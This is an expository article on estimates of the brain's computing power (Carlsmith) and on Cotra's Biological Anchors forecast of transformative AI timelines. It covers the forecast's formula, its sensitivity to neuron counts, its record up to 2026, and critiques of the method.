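Carlsmith uses the neuron count directly only when he estimates the compute needed for neurons' firing decisions. He multiplies the count by the compute needed to run a model of one neuron for a second. These models differ enormously in detail.

| Model of one neuron | FLOP per step | Time step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 100 billion | FLOP/s for 86 billion |
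|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial network | 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 10¹³ | 8.6×10¹² |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 1 ms | 13,000 | 1.3×10¹⁵ | 1.1×10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | 1.2×10¹⁷ | 1.0×10¹⁷ |
| Deep network imitating one cortical neuron | 2×10⁷ | 1 ms | 2×10¹⁰ | 2×10²¹ | 1.7×10²¹ |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model describes how charged atoms flow through a neuron's membrane. The Izhikevich model uses two short equations to reproduce many of the same firing patterns. Carlsmith uses the first three rows as his range and considers the Izhikevich model a sensible default. He thinks running Hodgkin–Huxley for every neuron would be more than enough.

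In his estimate, neurons need as much compute as synapses, despite being far fewer, because he counts computation for a synapse only when a spike arrives but for a neuron at every time step. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the report, suggested that a program could reduce the compute needed by collecting a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then calculating all its spikes at once.

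The last row comes from the main objection to these budgets, which concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its synapses. Dendrites can produce spikes of their own, so the effect of one input may depend on which others arrive nearby. Simple models leave this out and treat dendrites as wires that carry signals to the cell body. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one large cortical neuron, and they needed a network seven layers deep. When they removed the NMDA receptor currents from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

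Carlsmith finds the result suggestive but does not base his range on it. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network might suffice, and they were predicting the timing of individual spikes very precisely, which the brain's tasks may not require. An earlier study found that a two-layer network explained 94 per cent of the variation in a detailed model neuron's output, compared with 82 per cent for a single layer.

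He also reports a general argument from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to the organisation that published the report, for a limit on how much compute dendrites add. Because a dendrite branches like a tree, it can combine inputs only in local groups, and the number of combining steps cannot exceed the number of inputs. In a toy example, a neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,010 FLOPs without dendrites. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own threshold, raises this to 1,120. Even a branch for every input would multiply the FLOPs by only about 11. But this limit applies to a model that already counts compute for every input at every time step. In an estimate that counts compute only for spikes, a few hundred branches that need constant updating could raise the total a hundredfold.

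The distribution of neurons across brain regions also matters for the last row. Beniaguev and colleagues imitated a pyramidal neuron with over a thousand synapses, but the total assigns the same compute to every granule cell. Applying that figure only to the 16 billion neurons of the cortex gives 3×10²⁰ FLOP/s, about a sixth of the total for 100 billion neurons.

Newer evidence from human tissue makes the objection somewhat stronger. Eichler and colleagues review recordings from slices of cortex that surgeons removed from patients. Human pyramidal neurons have longer and more heavily branched dendrites than those of rodents, and their dendrites produce calcium-driven spikes, whereas rodent dendrites rely mainly on sodium. These findings make it harder to treat human dendrites as wires, but they don't establish how many FLOPs a good model of a human dendrite would take.

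### Learning and the other signals

The brain also changes as it works, so a machine that matches it has to learn. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per spike at a synapse for learning, the same as for the signal itself. Simple rules that strengthen a synapse when the neurons on both sides are active take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. The method that trains most artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Many changes in the brain are also too slow to need frequent computation. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 per cent of the small spines that carry synapses appeared or disappeared over two weeks.

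He still considers learning one of the largest uncertainties. Nobody knows which learning rule the brain uses, and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain may adjust ion channels, the pores in a neuron's membrane, as well as synapses. The brain has many more ion channels than synapses, so a model that included them could require much more compute.

Another objection is that neurons communicate by more than spikes. They release chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue, and glial cells respond to neurons and influence them. Carlsmith accepts that these signals matter but doubts that modeling them takes much compute. Neuropeptides, one group of these chemicals, travel slowly and act on whole populations of cells, and releasing one packet can take several hundred spikes. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so even if each needed as much compute as a neuron,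 they would at most double the estimate. If there were ten glia for every neuron, as was once believed, the same reasoning would multiply it by eleven.

Carlsmith's case for leaving out gap junctions, channels through which current passes directly from one neuron to another, is weaker. Gap junctions pass signals continuously, so a model may need to update them every millisecond. Those updates could then account for most of the estimated compute, unless gap junctions are about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because the experts he consulted regard them as minor.

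### The range, and the case for less

Adding the budgets for synapses, firing decisions and learning would give 3×10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers the inputs too rough for a factor of three to matter and keeps the range at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10 per cent.

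Carlsmith checked his range against programs that do part of the brain's work, as Moravec had done with the retina. An efficient image classifier uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten images a second, the rate at which people can recognise them. Carlsmith supposed that this task takes up 1 per cent of the visual cortex's capacity, that the visual cortex has 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, and that a classifier as good as a person would need 100 times as much computation. The whole brain then comes to 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. This agreement with his range is only weak support for it, since he admits that he more or less made up the first and last of these numbers. Estimates based on networks that predict the retina's output were higher, from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

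Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one. Groups of neurons often duplicate one another's work, perhaps because single neurons are unreliable. By one estimate, about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. He also tried the same kind of parts count on a computer chip, the V100, which has about 2×10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles a second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2×10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually delivers about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so someone who used this method without knowing how the chip worked would overestimate its performance by a factor of 200,000.

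Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, takes this argument further. He considers 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound on the compute needed for an AI with human-level general abilities. In his view, a programmer could write code for whatever a small column of 100 cortical neurons does, without simulating the neurons. Neurons are so slow that the brain must use many cells in parallel to do what a chip can do in a few quick steps.

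Critics reply that a graphics chip reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies large tables of numbers with few zeros, while activity in the brain is sparse. By one such estimate, running a brain-like network on this hardware would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and fetching the synaptic strengths from memory would be slower still. This is a good objection to copying the brain's network onto a single chip, but a weaker one to Byrnes, who doubts that anyone needs to copy the network. Carlsmith avoids the issue by assuming that the machine has all the memory it can use, so his range alone doesn't show which real computers would be enough.

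Simulations have not settled the matter. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of conditions, and a shortage of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

Pronold and colleagues describe an earlier model of the human brain that reached the full 86 billion neurons, but only by giving each neuron far fewer synapses than a real one has. They warn that this reduction probably changes the correlations between neurons' activity. Their own model keeps a realistic density of synapses but is much smaller, with 3.47 million neurons and 42.8 billion synapses, or about 12,000 per neuron. They judged it by how well its activity matched recordings and brain scans, not by its ability to perform tasks, which is what estimates of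 brain compute are about.

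## Biological Anchors: from brain compute to a model size and a date, 2020 to 2026

Carlsmith's range covers the compute needed to run a machine that does what a brain does, but not to train it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published Carlsmith's report, tried to include training. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and when somebody could afford it. The report is usually called Biological Anchors because each of its estimates starts from a biological quantity.

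### From brain compute to parameters

Cotra took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as her central estimate of brain compute, the same as Carlsmith's best guess. For a transformative model, she raised it tenfold, to 10¹⁶, to allow for the gap between human and evolved designs. In *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander explains that she based this adjustment on comparisons of machines with living things that do the same job, and of AI programs with animals that have similar computing power. Cotra judged, for example, that a program that plays the video game StarCraft was about as impressive as a honeybee.

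Cotra used figures from artificial networks to convert compute into a number of parameters. In 2020 a typical network performed 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processed an input. She expected a transformative model to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. She based this range on estimates that a synapse in the brain receives a spike 0.1 to 2 times a second, that people speak or read about 2.5 to 4 words a second, and that they react to events in a tenth to a quarter of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. The middle of that range, counted in orders of magnitude, is 10. She chose about 30 because she expected researchers to limit the number of parameters so that models would need less training data.

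parameters = 10¹⁶ / 30 ≈ 3×10¹⁴

Cotra notes that this parameter count is slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. The match is only a cross-check, since the divisor of 30 comes mainly from existing networks. Synapses do affect the result, because they enter the estimate of brain compute and are one of her three guides to how often a model uses each parameter. If the density-based synapse counts are right, her model has at least about as many parameters as the brain has synapses, and perhaps three times as many.

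### The training formula

Cotra calculates training compute as

training compute = F × H × K × Pᵅ

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| F | FLOP the model performs per subjective second | 10¹⁶ |
| P | number of parameters | 3×10¹⁴ |
| K, α | constants that convert parameters into the number of training examples | 1,700 and 0.8 |
| H | effective horizon length, in subjective seconds per example | 32 seconds to 1 year |

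A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second. The effective horizon length is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. In Alexander's examples, a slot machine pays out after a second, while it may take ten years to learn whether a new company was a good idea.

With the central values, K × Pᵅ comes to about 7×10¹⁴ examples, or two per parameter. Cotra also works through a smaller case, a model that learns new video games as quickly as a person. She gives it 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, 3×10⁹ parameters and a horizon of an hour, and gets 2×10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. (Her printed formula has 10¹¹ in place of the parameter count, but the answer is only right with 3×10⁹.)

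The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training might need feedback over similar periods. But a human overseer can reward behaviour that looks likely to lead to good results later, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. Cotra therefore used three ranges for the horizon, with medians of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and a year.

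Three other anchors bypass the parameter estimate. The lifetime anchor multiplies human brain compute by the billion seconds it takes to reach the age of 32, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this to 10²⁷ because AI models need far more data than a child does, and then to 10²⁸ because companies would probably have tried anything much cheaper already. The genome anchor keeps F at 10¹⁶ but replaces P with the 7.5×10⁸ bytes of the human genome. The evolution anchor assumes 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with the 10,000 FLOP/s of a nematode worm, over 10¹⁶ seconds, and doesn't use human brain compute.

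| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight | Rises with human brain compute as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | F |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | F¹·⁸ |
| Genome | 3×10³³ | 10% | F |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10³⁴ | 30% | F¹·⁸ |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | F¹·⁸ |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | no change |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low. Anchors that depend on human brain compute have 80 per cent of the weight. Cotra combined whole probability distributions, so the central values don't reproduce her medians. For the short horizon, the central values give 2×10³², twenty times her median. Later summaries also give somewhat different medians.

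### From training compute to a date

At 2020 prices of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a training run at the medium-horizon median would have cost 3×10¹⁷ dollars, thousands of times the world's yearly economic output. The forecast therefore depends on how fast that cost falls and how fast budgets rise. According to a summary by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years and that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the largest country's GDP. The result was a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and about 78 per cent by 2100.

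### How much the neuron count moves the date

Cotra did not calculate how a different neuron count would change her forecast, but the effect follows from her formula. Because P is F divided by 30, a change in brain compute (F) changes both the compute needed to run the model and the number of training examples. Training compute therefore rises as F × Fᵅ, or F¹·⁸. Cotra rounds this, writing that a change of one order of magnitude in F moves training compute by about two orders of magnitude.

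Suppose that the brain has 67 billion neurons, the average in the 2013 study of women, instead of 86 billion, and that synapses and brain compute fall in proportion. Then

training compute changes by a factor of (67/86)¹·⁸ ≈ 0.64

This is a fall of 0.2 orders of magnitude. To convert that fall into time, a forecaster needs the growth rate of effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Alexander's 2026 review of the forecast, effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, had expected 3.6-fold.

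| Change to one input | Change in training compute (orders of magnitude) | Shift at 3.6× a year | Shift at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 instead of 86 billion neurons | 0.2 | 4 months | 2 months |
| Ten times as many synapses | 1.8 | 3.2 years | 1.7 years |
| α of 1.0 instead of 0.8 | 2.9 | 5 years | 3 years |
| Horizon of a year instead of 32 seconds | 6 | 11 years | 6 years |
| Brain compute of 10¹⁷ instead of 10¹³ FLOP/s | 7.2 | 13 years | 7 years |

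These shifts apply to the neural network anchors. The same change in brain compute would move the lifetime and genome anchors only slightly more than half as much. The first row probably overstates the effect of the neuron count. Most of the neurons missing from the lower count are cerebellar cells with few synapses, so using that count would barely change the estimate of brain compute.

The row for α may understate the uncertainty. One reader of *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, an essay on this part of the model, understood it to argue that the exponent could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.6. With K fixed, that range alone would span almost 19 orders of magnitude. In practice, a forecaster would narrow the range by fitting K and α together to existing models, but the remaining uncertainty would still be far larger than that from any dispute about neurons.

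Alexander's figure of 3.6 for the expected yearly growth may be wrong. The rates Cotra assumed for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.5, and Alexander also gives 3.6 for the actual growth of compute before any gain from algorithms. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the lower neuron count brings the date forward by six months.

### The forecast's record

By 2026 a median of 2052 looked late. Alexander put the range of current opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 in 2022. He credited her with foreseeing that AI would improve mainly through larger training runs, and with forecasting the growth in spending and the fall in prices roughly correctly. He attributed the late date mostly to her estimate of algorithmic progress, which was about 30 per cent a year when the actual rate turned out to be about 200 per cent.

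His numbers come from John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, an update of Biological Anchors that lets AI speed up AI research. Davidson had moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. When Crox replaced its growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements, the model gave 2030.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. Her main source, a study of image classifiers, found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model. Later work found that measured progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, so she should have shortened the halving time instead.

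Later estimates are higher but still disagree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that imply gains of about three- to fourfold a year. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, but it measures a different quantity, the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's ability. That estimate also includes improvements made after the main training run.

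The choice matters for any comparison with Cotra's medians, which assume 2020 algorithms. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Six years of growth at the 3.6-fold annual rate that Alexander gives for compute alone would bring the largest training runs of 2026 to roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a hundred-thousandth of the short-horizon median before adjusting for six years of better algorithms, which changes the comparison a great deal.

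| Yearly gain from algorithms | Gain over six years | 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, in 2020 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (Cotra) | 5× | 5×10²⁶ |
| 3× (Epoch AI's measurement) | 730× | 7×10²⁸ |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 47,000× | 5×10³⁰ |

At the sixfold rate, a 10²⁶ FLOP model has reached half the short-horizon median but less than 1/6,000 of the medium-horizon median. At the threefold rate, it has passed only the lifetime anchor. Both rows assume that a rate estimated over one period held for all six years, so either could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

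The model size is easier to judge. GPT-3 had about 10¹¹ parameters. Leading companies now rarely publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about 10¹², still 300 times fewer than Cotra's 3×10¹⁴. Compute budgets also suggest that models are well below Cotra's figure. Training a standard network takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it is trained on. With 3×10¹⁴ parameters, 10²⁶ FLOP would cover only 6×10¹⁰ tokens, a fifth of what GPT-3 was trained on. A model trained with that much compute on more tokens than GPT-3 must therefore be much smaller, unless it uses only a small fraction of its parameters at a time.

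This shows that models with far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses can do a good deal of skilled work, but it doesn't refute Cotra's parameter estimate, which was for a transformative model. Alexander notes that by early 2026 AI could do many tasks that take a person hours. He concludes that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out, since models can do tasks lasting seconds and have not transformed the world. But the length of task a model can complete is different from the horizon over which it gets feedback in training. If models that learned mostly by predicting the next token can now work for hours, that is evidence that short-horizon training carries over to longer tasks, as Cotra thought it might.

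### Does a brain figure bear on the date at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the 1990s, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 essay written as invented dialogues with Moravec and others. He argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters, he says, can plot only the first. An estimate of the brain's computing power gives one data point for the third, but it comes from evolution, which built minds by very different means. It therefore doesn't show how much computing power human engineers would need in a given year.

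Yudkowsky compares the method to forecasting from energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and brains use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently. In the dialogue, Moravec replies that evolution works blindly, so engineers should need at most a few orders of magnitude more computing power than the brain, which is only about ten years of hardware progress. Yudkowsky answers that the requirement could be lower or higher than the brain's, and that nobody can even call the two about equally likely, so there is no reason to centre a forecast on the brain.

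In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits on the date. Epoch AI's summary similarly treats the forecast date for training one enormous model with 2020 methods as a soft upper bound on the arrival of transformative AI by any route, because that approach relies on brute force. An early arrival would be consistent with such a bound but would count more heavily against the published distribution, which gave only about an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030.

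Each side was partly right. Yudkowsky was right that knowledge of algorithms would matter more than biology, and that 2052 was probably too late. But he thought nobody could plot that knowledge, and Epoch AI has since measured it well enough to produce a forecast of 2030 from Davidson's model. Alexander adds that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. The nearest candidate is letting models reason at length before they answer, a practice that dates from about 2024, but Alexander considers this change too small to explain the error.

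David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of the review, made a narrower objection to the step from brain to model. As quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, he wrote that Cotra had put human designs about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind the brain by looking at things like dialysis machines, solar panels and a V100 chip. Most of these have nothing to do with the state of AI algorithms in 2020. The same comparison would have given a similar answer in 2000 or 2040, yet Cotra starts counting algorithmic progress from 2020. At the rate she assumes, twenty years of progress amounts to a factor of 100 to 1,000.

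Cotra's final calculation adjusts by one order of magnitude, not 2.5. The 2.5 orders seem to reflect only the comparison with machines, for which she cites a gap of one to three orders in energy use. The comparison with animals lowered the adjustment, and it did depend on what AI programs could do in 2020, as did the constants K and α and the divisor of 30. The objection therefore applies to only part of one input, but that input is important, because using the full 2.5 orders would have raised training compute by another 2.7 orders and delayed the date by three to five years. Alexander had not heard the point before and asked readers who knew the report better whether everyone had missed it.

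Many newer forecasts avoid the problem by leaving the brain out. They extrapolate the time horizon of AI systems, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a system completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) starts from a finding by Kwa and colleagues that this horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and models the horizon as a function of compute and algorithms. The AI Futures Project, another forecasting group, guessed that AI would start to improve itself seriously once it could handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months. A forecaster who uses this method also has to guess which task length matters, but doesn't need to know how many neurons or synapses a person has. The main exception among the newer forecasts is Davidson's model, which builds on Cotra's. Crox updated the growth rates in Davidson's model to get a date of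 2030.
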